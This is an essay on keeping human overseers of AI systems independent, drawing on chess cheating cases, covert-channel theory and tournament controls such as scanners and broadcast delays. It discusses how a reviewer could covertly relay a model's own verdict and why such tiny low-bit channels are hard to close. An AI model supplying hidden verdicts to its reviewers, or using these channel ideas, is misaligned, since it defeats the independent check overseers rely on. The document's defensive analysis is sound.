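# Detecting hidden help: what chess, bridge, poker and exams teach about keeping human overseers of AI independent

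## How hidden help reaches a person under supervision

Companies that build or use AI systems often have a person check the systems' work. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) might pause until someone approves its next command, or a rater might read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Both checks assume that the person does the judging. If a model secretly supplies the verdict, the log looks the same, but the organisation doesn't get an independent opinion. It gets a model's opinion, which it may already have had.

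Organisers of chess, bridge, poker and exams have faced this problem for decades, with players and candidates in the position of the reviewer. They fight covert assistance, which is help that a person receives during a task in breach of its rules and hides from those supervising it. Some of their cases, including failures, are well documented and therefore useful to anyone who now has to keep the people who check AI honest.

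### Jobs that need an independent judgment

An oversight role is a job in which a person's approval, score or verdict should serve as an independent check on an AI system. One such job is approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was built to ask its users before it ran commands or modified files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that set in as people stopped looking closely at what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It also describes a study in which experimenters replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, but it still advises people to review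 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train and compare models, so a rater who copies a model's ratings passes that model's preferences on to the models trained on them. Auditors work more slowly, reviewing logs, transcripts and test results, and report whether a system behaves as its developer says.

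European law will soon require human overseers for some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight as amended in 2026, requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The article does not address overseers who take their verdict from another model. Two people who each secretly asked the same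 program could arguably satisfy the wording of the biometric rule, even though the operator would be getting only one judgment.

### Permitted tools and covert help

Many overseers use AI with their employer's permission, and they probably should, given how much output there is to check. Help is covert when it breaks the rules and is concealed, even if the tool is one that others use openly. In the late 1990s Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, promoted Advanced Chess, a format in which both players openly consulted a computer during the game. Secretly consulting the same program at an ordinary tournament is cheating.

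The people relying on a verdict can adjust for a permitted tool but not for covert help. They know which model the permitted tool runs on and can measure its errors, so they can decide how much less weight to give the human's signature.

The Claude Code study allows a rough estimate of how much would be lost. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so a manager who used both checks would have stopped 943. If every tester had secretly relayed the automated verdict, they would have looked like excellent reviewers, with a catch rate of 89% instead of 13.6%, but they would have added nothing to the automated check.

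Six commands is not much to lose, so with reviewers this inattentive, secret help from a separate and better checker may be an improvement. Help from the system under review, or from a closely related one, would not be, because it would approve the errors that matter most.

Automation bias is a different problem. A reviewer who accepts whatever explanation the agent prints next to its command is not reaching an independent verdict, but has hidden nothing and may have broken no rule. The remedy is a better interface or better training, since there is no secret channel to look for.

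### The four links

In 2015 the grandmaster Vladislav Tkachiev ran a filmed test of how easy it had become to get hidden help in chess. According to ChessBase's *Tkachiev* (2015), a hidden colleague watched the games over closed-circuit video, worked out key moves on a laptop and sent them by radio to a tiny receiver in Tkachiev's ear. Tkachiev beat Daniil Dubov, a grandmaster of about equal strength, in two fast games. Dubov declined a third, and Tkachiev and his colleague then told him what they had done.

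The stunt contains every part that covert assistance needs:

- The outgoing feed is the path by which the helper learns what the person is facing. Tkachiev's was the video link; a live broadcast or a hidden camera would also do.
- The helper is the person or program that works out the advice. The man at the laptop was some 550 rating points weaker than either player, which did not matter, because he had an engine, a chess program far stronger than any human.
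- The return channel carries the advice back. It can be an earpiece, a display or an accomplice's gesture.
- The person has to act on the advice, in time and without giving the game away.

If any one of these fails, so does the help. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026), a proposal for exam papers that candidates read through eyewear issued by the organiser, divides exam cheating into closely parallel stages: possession of a device, capture of the page, exfiltration of the image, and solution. The first three stages concern getting the question out, and the answer's return is only the end of the fourth. That makes sense for an exam, where the questions are secret until the session starts. A chess position is often on public display, so the feed may take no effort and most of the difficulty is in the return channel.

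Getting the material to the helper can be even easier in AI oversight. If the helper is the model that produced the output under review, it already has the material, so there is no outgoing transmission to block. A reviewer who consults a different model has to get the text to it somehow, which can leave traces.

### Which control acts on which link

| Control | Link it acts on | What can get past it |
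|---|---|---|
| Physical search of people and rooms | Devices that serve as feed or return channel | An accomplice who carries nothing |
| Barriers | Signals by sight | Sound, radio, agreed timing |
| Broadcast delay | A feed taken from the broadcast | A camera or an accomplice in the room |
| Shutting off networks | Feed and return channel over phone or wireless links | Gestures; a program running on the person's own device |
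| Statistical triggers | The person acting on the advice | Rare hints |
| Records and informants | People and messages at any link, usually afterwards | A person working alone with a program that keeps no log |

Each control misses something, so organisers combine several. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* prescribe random checks at a walk-through gate during play and a 15-minute delay on internet transmission for the main European championships, where players may not bring their own pens or watches. The Indian sports outlet The Bridge reported that officials at the 2025 World Cup had thermal screening and two other kinds of detector. A "linear" detector picks up devices that are transmitting over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. A "non-linear" one responds to the semiconductors inside a device, so it can detect even an earpiece that stays switched off until the critical moment.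 Few events can afford all this. The international chess federation, FIDE, sets minimum requirements for each event in *FPL Protection Measures 2024* and encourages organisers to go further, with the general rule that the resources should be "reasonable and proportional" to the nature and level of the tournament.

Controls on the helper are the least common. Rules can at least apply to a human helper. FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* count trainers, relatives, spectators, journalists and even arbiters as "supporting persons" when they take part in cheating, which covers relays through the playing hall like the one alleged at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. If the helper is a commercial AI model, an exam board might try to make the model refuse. *SEOYUN* (2026) proposes exam pages designed so that a model shown a photograph of them declines to answer. It includes a plan for testing the design but has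 claimed no reduction in leaked answers so far.

Statistical triggers are numerical thresholds in a person's results that start a closer inspection. Unlike the rest, they require no knowledge of how the advice travelled, because they depend only on what the person did with it. That makes them attractive to anyone who suspects a channel but cannot find it. However, they can miss help that is given only rarely. Kenneth Regan, whose software screened the World Cup games, acknowledges in a letter in ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* that help on a single move will not show up in his analyses, though help on nearly every move does.

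### How small a hint can be

Information theory measures, in bits, how much information a return channel has to carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of four equally likely options takes two bits, one of eight takes three, and one of *N* takes log₂ *N*.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimated that a typical position has around 30 legal moves. If we round that to 32, identifying one move takes 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32. Shannon also took a typical game to last about 40 moves, so an engine's choices for one player's whole game would fit in about 40 × 5 = 200 bits, the size of a 25-letter text message at 8 bits per letter.

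A strong player needs far less. Tkachiev estimated that help two or three times a game would be enough, which is 10 to 15 bits. Even less can be enough, because the helper need not name the move. In a 1996 game against Viswanathan Anand, Kasparov considered a tempting pawn push for a long time, could not make it work, played something else and drew. His team's computer showed afterwards that the push won. According to ChessBase, Kasparov concluded that a single bit, the word "now", would have been enough, because he would have kept looking until he found the win.

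A helper who may say "now" at any one of 40 moves can convey about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) over the whole game. Silence also carries information, because it means "nothing special here". At any given move, though, the player is waiting for one yes or no. The number of bits doesn't measure how much the signal helps. In simulations with one engine advising a weaker one, *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that a single well-timed hint raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.71.

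Oversight verdicts carry very little information. A choice between "approve" and "reject", or between answer A and answer B, takes at most 1 bit, and a score on a seven-point scale takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. An auditor's written findings are much longer and would be hard to convey by gesture, but an auditor as skilled at auditing as Kasparov was at chess needs only to be told which transcript to examine, and picking one out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

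Approvals usually fall well short of their 1 bit, because the two answers are so unequal. When outcomes have different probabilities *p*, the average information per verdict is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*). With 97% approvals and 3% refusals that gives

0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.19 bits.

A hundred such verdicts carry about 19 bits between them. The helper could stay silent through 97 prompts and signal three times. (The 97% is what users actually approve, and the right share may well be different, but dangerous commands are presumably rare in ordinary work, so the sum would not change much.)

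### Why so small a channel is hard to close

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long ago. A covert channel is a path by which two programs communicate even though the system's design forbids it. For instance, a program with access to secrets might leak them by varying how long it takes to acknowledge a message. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) drew on work at the US Naval Research Laboratory to argue that designers can never totally eliminate such channels from practical high-security systems. They also criticized the usual measure of the danger, capacity, which is the rate in bits per unit of time that a channel can sustain in the long run.

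Their counterexample is a channel that keeps getting slower. The first bit takes 1 clock tick, the second 2, the third 4, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and the channel's capacity is exactly zero. Yet 4 bits get through in 15 ticks without error. A fifth bit brings the total to 31 ticks, so if a tick is one second, the channel can carry a chess move in about half a minute.

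Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", under which a designer should state what length of message matters, how quickly it would have to arrive, and how accurately. For a chess player the answer might be 5 bits within several minutes. For someone approving commands it is 1 bit before the next click. Errors in the signal offer little protection, because if the receiver misreads one signal in ten, sending it three times and going with the majority brings the error rate under 3%.

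Slowing a channel down or adding noise helps, but it also hinders honest users. In one example, every user of a database must agree before an update goes through, so a spy can leak a bit by refusing. Making all users refuse at random some of the time would make the spy's signal harder to read. But if fifteen users each refuse one time in ten, an honest update needs 1/0.9¹⁵ attempts on average, or nearly five. Tournament organisers face a similar tradeoff when they delay a broadcast that people want to watch live.

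The designer of a computer system can at least try to list everything that two programs share, but nobody can list everything that a person in a playing hall or an office might see, hear or feel while choosing a move or deciding whether to click "approve". Investigators therefore have to look more at the person's own decisions, where small hints are again the hardest to find. In simulations for *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), a monitor that judged only the quality of the moves had essentially no power to detect a player who took five engine moves a game, even over forty games.

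## Chess players helped by an accomplice or a hidden phone, 2010 to 2024

FIDE has ruled on several cases of engine help during tournament games. In four of the best documented, from 2010 to 2024, the proof came from phones, a phone bill and confessions, with little from the moves themselves.

### The captain's walk, 2010

At the 2010 Chess Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Siberia, Sébastien Feller, a 19-year-old French grandmaster, scored 6 points from 9 games and won the gold medal and €5,000 for the best result on board five. The Olympiad is a team event in which each country fields four players per match, and board five is the reserve's place.

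Two years later FIDE's ethics commission found that Feller had received engine help through two other people. According to its judgment, excerpted at length in ChessBase's *FIDE confirms sanctions in French cheating case* (2012), Cyril Marzolo, an international master (the title below grandmaster), stayed in France, followed Feller's games live on the internet and analysed them with several engines. He texted his suggestions to two phones, Feller's and that of Arnaud Hauchard, the French team's captain and coach. Hauchard kept both phones, read the messages outside the playing area, then walked back in and passed on the move.

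In *French cheating*, the chess journalist Doggers (2011) reported how Jean-Claude Moingt, then president of the French Chess Federation, had explained the codes. Each text message looked like a French mobile number, so anyone who glanced at the screen would have seen nothing odd. The digits gave the move number and the squares where the move started and ended.

In the hall, Hauchard signalled by where he stood. Each of the eight people seated at the match's four boards represented one letter and one number on the chessboard. Stopping behind Vladislav Tkachiev's opponent and then behind Laurent Fressinet's opponent meant c2. (Tkachiev, who later filmed the earpiece test, publicly backed the federation's investigation.) Two stops carry 6 bits, enough to identify any of the 64 squares. The signal gave only the destination square, but ChessBase pointed out that a player of Feller's strength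 can easily work out which piece to move there.

Marzolo told FIDE that there were several ways of signalling, depending on the layout of the hall, and that he was not sure which one Feller and Hauchard had used. The details of the seat code therefore depend on Moingt's account of what federation officials heard at a meeting with the two men after the Olympiad.

The help was patchy. Marzolo recalled sending moves in eight of the nine games, including practically all of them from move 12 on against Artyom Timofeev but no more than five against Tamaz Gelashvili. In the match against Austria, Hauchard and Feller had trouble relaying the moves, and Feller lost. Marzolo said that Feller then wanted to stop because of Hauchard's mistakes in relaying moves, and that Hauchard kept reminding him how much they had already spent on the phones. The relay also took time. When team-mates asked Hauchard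 how Feller could lose with a computer helping him, he answered that the system had worked badly at first and that later Feller sometimes ran short of time after move 30 or 35.

### A text message on a table

While France was playing Austria on 27 September 2010, Marzolo was in Nancy at the home of Joanna Pomian, vice-president of the French federation. He was working for her and using a phone line she had lent him. He briefly left the room, leaving his phone on the table, and Pomian read a text that arrived, apparently from Hauchard, telling him to send the moves. Marzolo's absence from his computer may partly explain why the relay was failing that day.

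Since Pomian paid for the line, she could look up its records. According to ChessBase, Marzolo had sent nearly 200 texts to Feller and Hauchard during the Olympiad, almost all of them during Feller's games. On 30 September she showed the records to Laurent Vérat, the federation's executive director, who alerted Moingt in Siberia.

The federation also asked a court in Nanterre to have a bailiff transcribe the texts themselves. The judge refused in March 2011, according to the federation's statement, which Doggers (2011) translated in *French cheating case*. The judge held that Marzolo, as the line's regular user, had a right to confidential correspondence even though Pomian was the subscriber, and that only criminal or security matters could override that right. The judge also ordered the federation to pay €7,500 in costs.

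That ruling protected the content of the messages, but the federation still knew who had texted whom and when. FIDE later relied on the itemised bill. The bill alone was weak evidence, because friends do text each other about a game in progress. The defence reasonably argued that the number of texts did not prove cheating and that nobody had shown Marzolo analysing the games on a computer. But the bill matched what Pomian had read on the screen, and the people involved had begun to talk.

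Moingt, Vérat and a third official testified that Feller and Hauchard had admitted the cheating to them on 11 October 2010 and said they had done the same at two earlier tournaments. Both men later denied it. In a statement published by Chessdom (2011), Feller rejected all the charges and blamed chess politics for them. Three team-mates testified that Hauchard had confessed to them in January 2011, although he first told one of them, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, that he had only known of the scheme and covered it up. Marzolo, who told FIDE that he had done it "just for money", admitted his part in August 2011 in a conciliation procedure that reduced his French penalty.

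An appeal court in Versailles suspended the French federation's penalties against Feller and Hauchard because the wrong body within the federation had asked for tougher ones, as Doggers reported in a later *French cheating case* article (2011). FIDE's ethics commission then excluded Hauchard from FIDE tournaments for three years, Feller for two years and nine months, and Marzolo for 18 months, half of it suspended (*French Team*, 2012). It punished Hauchard most heavily because of his responsibilities as captain, and took into account that Feller was very young and that his own captain had instigated the scheme. FIDE's *2010 Olympiad Medals* (2013) named Poland's Mateusz Bartel as the gold medallist on board five. In 2019 a court in Thionville gave Feller a suspended six-month prison sentence for fraud.

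### Three phones in toilets

A player who hides a phone with a chess engine on it needs neither the analyst nor the captain. He memorizes the position, enters it into the phone, and returns to the board with the engine's move. There are no text messages to find and no paid accomplice who might confess, and delaying the broadcast makes no difference. However, he has to leave the board repeatedly and keep the phone somewhere it could be found.

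In the sixth round of the Dubai Open in April 2015, the Armenian grandmaster Tigran Petrosian complained to the chief arbiter that his opponent, the Georgian champion Gaioz Nigalidze, was going to the toilet after every move at a crucial stage of their game. According to Digital Trends, Petrosian said that he had twice replied at once so that Nigalidze could not leave, and that Nigalidze made mistakes both times. This was a clever test because it cut off the suspected source of help and checked whether his play got worse. But it covered only two moves, and a player who really needed the toilet might also play badly.

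Officials searched Nigalidze and found nothing, according to The National's *Chess grandmaster Gaioz Nigalidze banned from Dubai Open for using electronic device*. The tournament director, Yahya Mohammed, told Radley what happened next, in *Chess striving to flush out technology cheats*. The club had 24 security cameras, but none inside the four toilet cubicles, and Nigalidze consistently used the second one. On his last visit he stayed for 10 to 15 minutes without flushing. Mohammed sent in a cleaner, who found a phone wrapped in toilet paper. Nigalidze said the phone was not his, but it was logged in to his Facebook account, and a chess app on it was showing the position from his game.

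FIDE's ethics commission found grandmaster Nigalidze guilty of analysing his game at the 2015 Dubai Open with a chess engine, which it said was on an iPod (*Allegations of cheating against GM Nigalidze in Dubai Open, 2015*, 2015). It banned him for three years and revoked his grandmaster title. By then he had admitted his guilt, and FIDE said he kept his international master title because he had been remorseful and cooperative. FIDE also said this was the first cheating case it had decided since greatly increasing the penalties in November 2014.

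Igors Rausis first attracted suspicion through his rating. At 58 he was the oldest player in the world's top 100, with 2686 points. According to ChessBase India (2019), he got there by choosing weak tournaments and beating opponents rated more than 400 points below him, gaining 0.8 points a win. In the month before his exposure he gained 17.3 points, equivalent to about 22 such wins. The rules allowed this, and a strong grandmaster with enough patience could do it honestly, so it justified watching him but not much more.

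In July 2019 Igors Rausis was playing in an open tournament in Strasbourg with a first prize of €1,000. Someone found a phone in a toilet he had just used, and he signed a declaration that it was his, according to Doggers, in *GM Igors Rausis Under Cheating Investigation*. FIDE's *Official statement regarding Igors Rausis* (2019) confirmed that arbiters had inspected him during the third round and found hard evidence, and that he had publicly admitted using a smartphone for help during the game. A photograph of him on the toilet with a phone also spread online, though it is unclear how it was taken, according to The New Daily's *Chess grandmaster caught cheating with phone on toilet in embarrassing photo* (2019). Few organisers would want to gather evidence by photographing players in the toilet, which is one reason a cubicle is such a good hiding place. FIDE banned Rausis for six years,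 twice as long as Nigalidze, because he had confessed to several violations. It also revoked his grandmaster title.

The third player, Kirill Shevchenko, was 22 and among the world's top 100 when he played in the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla in October 2024. He lasted two rounds, drawing with Bassem Amin and then beating Francisco Vallejo Pons. Both opponents noticed his frequent trips to the toilet. Amin raised it privately, and Vallejo complained to the arbiter during the second round, which led to a search of the toilets, according to *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. The arbiters found a phone with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it because a guest would need it at night.

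The phone was locked, so the arbiters could not open it to look for its owner, as Mohammed had done in Dubai. In FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), a first panel reported that the chief arbiter had the bathroom locked and waited to see who would come back. Shevchenko tried the locked door and did not use another bathroom that was open. *Shevchenko Expelled From Spanish Team Championship After Phone Found In Toilet* (McGourty, 2024) reports that the arbiters also linked him to the phone by the handwriting on the note. The organisers expelled him and changed both results to losses. On 18 October he admitted by email that he had used a phone during the game against Vallejo.

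He said that he had opened Lichess, a chess website and app, on the phone but denied that this had affected the game. A statistical analysis of his moves was inconclusive. The first panel was certain that he had tried to cheat but not that he had actually done so. It banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his title.

Both sides appealed. In August 2025, FIDE's appeal decision in *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) kept the ban but revoked the title. The appeal panel held that an attempt is as serious as a success under FIDE's code, and that the confession made the distinction irrelevant anyway. It also refused to excuse the attempt for being clumsy, since that would suggest that only sophisticated cheating matters. The panel sided with Shevchenko in giving no weight to a report that a cleaner had found another phone the day before, because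 nobody had produced evidence of it.

The appeal panel's approach seems right to me as a matter of deterrence, but the first panel had noticed something real.

 A hidden phone and a confession can establish that a player sought help, and still leave open how much help he got.

### What a search at the door would have caught

A search of Feller would have found nothing, because he carried no device. Moingt testified that the guards in Khanty-Mansiysk searched people only for weapons or explosives, and that anyone could take a phone into the hall.

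Dubai had signs banning phones but no scanners at the entrance, although the same tournament had banned a player in 2008 for receiving texted moves from someone watching the live broadcast, according to Chess Daily News. A scanner would probably have stopped Nigalidze if he brought the phone in on the day of the game. Searching him during the game was too late because the phone was already in the cubicle. In Melilla, the note suggests that Shevchenko meant to leave the phone there for some time, and the restroom was near the public facilities, so he might have been able to plant it without passing a checkpoint. A door search works against hidden phones only if the toilets are inside the searched area and someone checks them before play starts.

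In Dubai and Melilla, opponents' complaints did more than equipment to expose the cheating. An opponent has a strong reason to pay attention and sits across the board for hours. But frequent absences are poor evidence by themselves. When the organisers of the 2016 Olympiad required players to tell an arbiter before leaving the playing area, the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman and others petitioned against the rule, arguing among other things that frequent toilet trips do not indicate cheating. Arbiters in Dubai and Melilla treated the absences as a reason to investigate, and they knew where to look because the player kept using the same cubicle or bathroom. A player who wanted help only two or three times in a game, which Tkachiev thought was enough, would give an opponent much less to notice.

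Hauchard was harder to catch because, as a captain, he had every reason to be in the hall, and walking between the boards or pausing behind a chair looked like part of his job. Vachier-Lagrave, whose own seat was part of the code, noticed that Hauchard was tense and kept walking out, but he did not report seeing any signals. After the tip-off, Moingt watched Hauchard and saw him come and go, type and talk on the phone, but could not catch him passing a move.

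Searching the captain as well as the players would have helped only partly. He read the phones outside, so he could have left them at the bar, memorized the square and walked through any scanner. Arbiters would also have had to keep him from returning to the boards once he had been out of their sight, which would have made it hard for him to look after his four players.

His position also affected what happened once the federation knew. Moingt told Hauchard, himself a suspect, about the suspicions and asked him to leave Feller, the other suspect, out of the last match. Moingt did not tell the tournament's arbiter. He later said that he had no concrete evidence and did not know what would happen to the French players in Siberia if the case became public. He had consulted Roberto Rivello, the head of FIDE's ethics commission, who advised him to handle it internally and later chaired the panel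 that judged the case in 2012. An employer whose team leader was feeding verdicts to a reviewer could also be tempted to keep the matter in-house.

The live broadcast was the one link that did not depend on Hauchard. If the organisers had delayed it long enough, Marzolo's advice would have reached Feller after he had moved, whoever relayed it.

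## Searches, scanners and broadcast delay at the 2022 Sinquefield Cup

Organisers in Saint Louis introduced such a delay in September 2022, partway through the Sinquefield Cup, an elite tournament of classical chess, in which games can last for hours. In the third round, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American who had entered as a late replacement, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. Before the fourth round, Carlsen withdrew from a tournament for the first time in his career and posted a cryptic message, which led to speculation that he thought Niemann had cheated.

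In *2022 Sinquefield Cup Chief Arbiter's Statement*, Bird (2022) wrote that officials had already been scanning players with metal detectors before games and at random afterwards, watching them closely, and sending the games for statistical screening. After round 3, Bird and a senior colleague asked for radio-frequency scanners and a 15-minute broadcast delay. The organisers agreed immediately, despite the expense, last-minute technical problems and the loss of a truly live show. Bird also stated that he had no indication of unfair play by anyone in any round.

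Nobody has produced evidence that Niemann cheated at the board. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found none, either at the Sinquefield Cup or at his other over-the-board tournaments of the preceding three years. *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* reports that a statistical analysis of his games supported this finding. FIDE's ethics commission cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation because he had reasonable grounds for suspicion, though no evidence confirmed it. It fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, and held that he should have complained to the organisers in confidence during the tournament.

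Niemann admitted to cheating in some online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever having cheated over the board, as Saxena (2026) recounts in *Chess-Nakamura criticises FIDE's anti-cheating measures at Candidates tournament*. Chess.com concluded that he had "most likely" cheated in more than 100 games on its platform, according to DW's *Chess* (2022). In its decision, as quoted by KEYT, FIDE noted that the online cheating took place in rated games, although Niemann had spoken of unrated ones. The admission helps to explain why Carlsen was suspicious, but it does not indicate how anyone could have passed Niemann a move in Saint Louis. A player at home can open an engine in another window, but in a playing hall he needs a device or an accomplice, and officials can look for both.

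### What each scanner picks up

A metal detector produces a changing magnetic field, which creates small currents in nearby metal, and the detector senses the field of those currents. It easily finds a phone, but a tiny receiver contains far less metal, and DW reported that transmission devices can now be small enough to go undetected. Raising the sensitivity helps somewhat, but zips and belt buckles then set off the alarm too.

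Radio-frequency scanners detect transmissions, so they can reveal a phone that is exchanging data or an accomplice's transmitter while it is sending. They miss anything that is switched off, so a scan at the door is no use against a device that the player switches on at move 20. They also miss a phone running an engine in flight mode, because it transmits nothing, and a simple receiver gives off very little. Monitoring the hall throughout the game is better than scanning only at the door, but a signal may last less than a second, and the arbiter still has to work out who received it.

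Tony Rich, executive director of the Saint Louis Chess Club, said in an interview reported by Chessdom (2022) that the club had added a third kind of scanner by the US Championship that October. This non-linear detector, like the one at the 2025 World Cup, finds electronics even when they are switched off or have no battery. It sends out a radio signal, which most objects reflect at the same frequency, but semiconductor junctions distort the signal and return some of its energy at two or three times that frequency. Corroded metal joints can give a similar echo, so an officer has to check what caused it.

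Of the three, the semiconductor detector is the best suited to finding a hidden earpiece, but it works only at close range and only on the person the officer searches. At the World Fischer Random Championship in Reykjavik, held a few weeks after the Sinquefield Cup, organisers also had a doctor look into the ears of selected players.

Thorough searches also protect honest players. In *Nepo asked for extra measures against Niemann in St Louis*, Svensen reports that Ian Nepomniachtchi, who was also playing, asked the organisers for extra measures as soon as he learned that Niemann would take part. Nepomniachtchi said they added none until Carlsen had left. If the organisers had scanned everyone for electronics from the first round, Niemann would have had a much better answer to the rumours. A clean result from a metal detector could not settle much, and nobody could repeat the search later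 with better equipment.

### FIDE's three levels of protection

FIDE's current rules, *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024), sort tournaments into three levels according to what is at stake. They have applied since 18 November 2024.

| Level | Events | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | World events, major continental championships, prize funds above €100,000, and all-play-all tournaments with an average rating of at least 2650 (2450 for women's events) | A fair-play team with no other duties; random and post-game checks; regular checks of the venue; secure storage for devices; statistical screening of all games |
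| Increased | National championships, minor continental events, tournaments that count towards titles, prize funds of €15,000 or more, and all-play-all tournaments averaging at least 2500 (2300 for women's events) | A fair-play specialist; separate or monitored toilets and refreshment areas; suitable detectors; random checks where reasonable |
| Standard | National youth championships and all other FIDE-rated events | One person in charge, who may have other duties; at least one type of device from FIDE's list; random checks encouraged |

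FIDE's older *Anti-Cheating Protection Measures* (2018) still applied at the time of the Sinquefield Cup. They required an organiser at the maximum level to adopt at least two measures from a short list, employ an anti-cheating arbiter, and keep watches and metal pens out of the playing area. FIDE advised that a hand-held metal detector would be enough in most cases and should be the first choice even at the top level. The routine in Saint Louis during rounds 1 to 3 was therefore roughly what FIDE recommended.

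The 2024 version drops that advice and adds non-linear scanners, thermal cameras, Bluetooth scanners and signal detectors to its equipment list. FIDE also expects many more staff. At events run by its Global Strategy Commission, such as the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, the team should have one fair-play specialist for every 50 players.

For lower-level tournaments, the rules have become looser in some respects. The 2018 measures were mandatory for all FIDE-rated tournaments, though smaller ones could apply for waivers. For now, the 2024 measures are mandatory only for world events and events that receive FIDE money, and the requirements at the increased level are recommendations. FIDE raised the rating threshold for that level from 2400 to 2500 but lowered the prize threshold from €20,000 to €15,000, so some tournaments moved up and others down.

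The 2024 protection measures still seem to be in force. In late 2025 FIDE's Council approved changes to the fair-play definitions and to the financial and title regulations, but its published decisions mention no change to the protection measures (FIDE, 2025). The regulations for the world championship match in Geneva, scheduled for 22 November to 13 December 2026, refer to the 2024 text (FIDE, 2026).

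Neither version lists a broadcast delay. The people running the tournament may decide whether to use one, except at events with their own rule, such as the main European championships. For instance, the Saint Louis Chess Club's *2025 Cairns Cup Regulations* (2025) leave "any anti-cheating measures" to the chief arbiter. That freedom is useful in the middle of a tournament, as Bird found, but players may reasonably wonder whom the new measure is aimed at.

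### How long a player can wait

Frederic Friedel, who co-founded ChessBase, had proposed a broadcast delay to FIDE in 2005, after players at the world championship tournament in San Luis, Argentina, voiced suspicions of signalling. *Revisited* (Friedel, 2022) describes a system in which sensor boards show the moves inside the hall as usual, while software holds them for 15 minutes before sending them to the internet. The moves then appear online at the pace they were played.

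A helper following the broadcast from another city sees the opponent's move only after the delay, then needs time to consult an engine and send the answer. Meanwhile, the player's clock is running. He can wait for the advice and lose some minutes, or move without it, which makes the advice useless, at least for that move. A delay therefore works when it is longer than the player can wait, which depends on the time control and on how often he wants help.

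At the 2025 Sinquefield Cup, the Grand Chess Tour (2025) gave each player 90 minutes for the first 40 moves plus 30 seconds for every move, so about 110 minutes in all. Let *D* be the delay in minutes, *a* the time the helper needs, and *m* the average time the player spends on moves without help. He can get help on *k* of his first 40 moves if

*k* × (*D* + *a*) + (40 − *k*) × *m* ≤ 110.

This calculation assumes that the helper needs one minute and the player can make his other moves in 100 seconds each. That is faster than the even pace of 165 seconds, but players often know the first dozen moves by heart. With a 15-minute delay, three assisted moves take 3 × 16 = 48 minutes and the other 37 take about 62, which just fits within the player's available time. This supports Nepomniachtchi's objection that the 15-minute delay in Saint Louis still left an opportunity to get help two or three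 times a game.

He thought that organisers who wanted to be completely sure needed a delay of at least 30 minutes. At the same pace, a player could get help on every move with no delay, on ten moves with a 5-minute delay, and on one move with a 30-minute delay. With the 30-minute delay, the player could get help on two moves by making the other 38 in about 76 seconds each, which is uncomfortable but possible. Organisers therefore can't be completely sure even with a 30-minute delay, because one well-timed hint can help a lot.

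A long think does not show that a player is cheating, either. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, Hikaru Nakamura spent 67 minutes and 44 seconds on his 13th move against Javokhir Sindarov (The Express Tribune, 2026), and Wei Yi spent almost 48 minutes on a move against the same opponent (Lichess, 2026). Players may think for as long as their clocks allow, and an arbiter who treated every long think as suspicious would often question honest players. The long thinks hurt both players, though. Nakamura's move was inaccurate and he lost, while Wei later had six minutes left for ten moves and blundered.

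The calculation above favours the cheat by assuming that he knows when to wait. Without a delay, the helper can tell him when a position deserves a long think, and Kasparov said that the single word "now" would have been enough. With a 15-minute delay, that signal usually arrives after the player has moved, so he has to recognise the critical moments himself and wait. Strong players can often do this, but an unnecessary wait uses as much time as a useful one.

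In other respects the calculation overstates the player's difficulty. If the opponent thinks for 20 minutes, the helper sees the position after 15 and has five minutes to prepare answers to the most likely moves, without using any of the player's time. Some advice, such as "Attack on the kingside", may also still be useful a quarter of an hour later.

### Five minutes in Reykjavik, thirty in Saint Louis

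In October 2022 the Saint Louis Chess Club doubled its broadcast delay to 30 minutes for the US Championship, while the organisers of an event in Reykjavik chose five, as DW reported. The Reykjavik games were rapid, so a five-minute delay would hinder a cheat more than in a classical game, where it would be little more than a nuisance. At the Grand Chess Tour's rapid time control, 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, a player has about 32 minutes for 40 moves. Waiting five minutes uses about 16% of that, the same share as waiting 17 minutes in the classical game.

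The Reykjavik organisers also planned for spectators leaving the building, since someone who sees a move and then uses a phone outside can get around the broadcast delay. They collected all electronic devices, including wristwatches, and made anyone who left wait five minutes to get them back. Plain-clothes security staff sat in the audience, ready to film odd behaviour, such as a spectator scratching an ear just before a player moved. This seems a sensible way to design a delay, because a delay fails if moves can get out of the hall faster by another route.

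### The case against a delay

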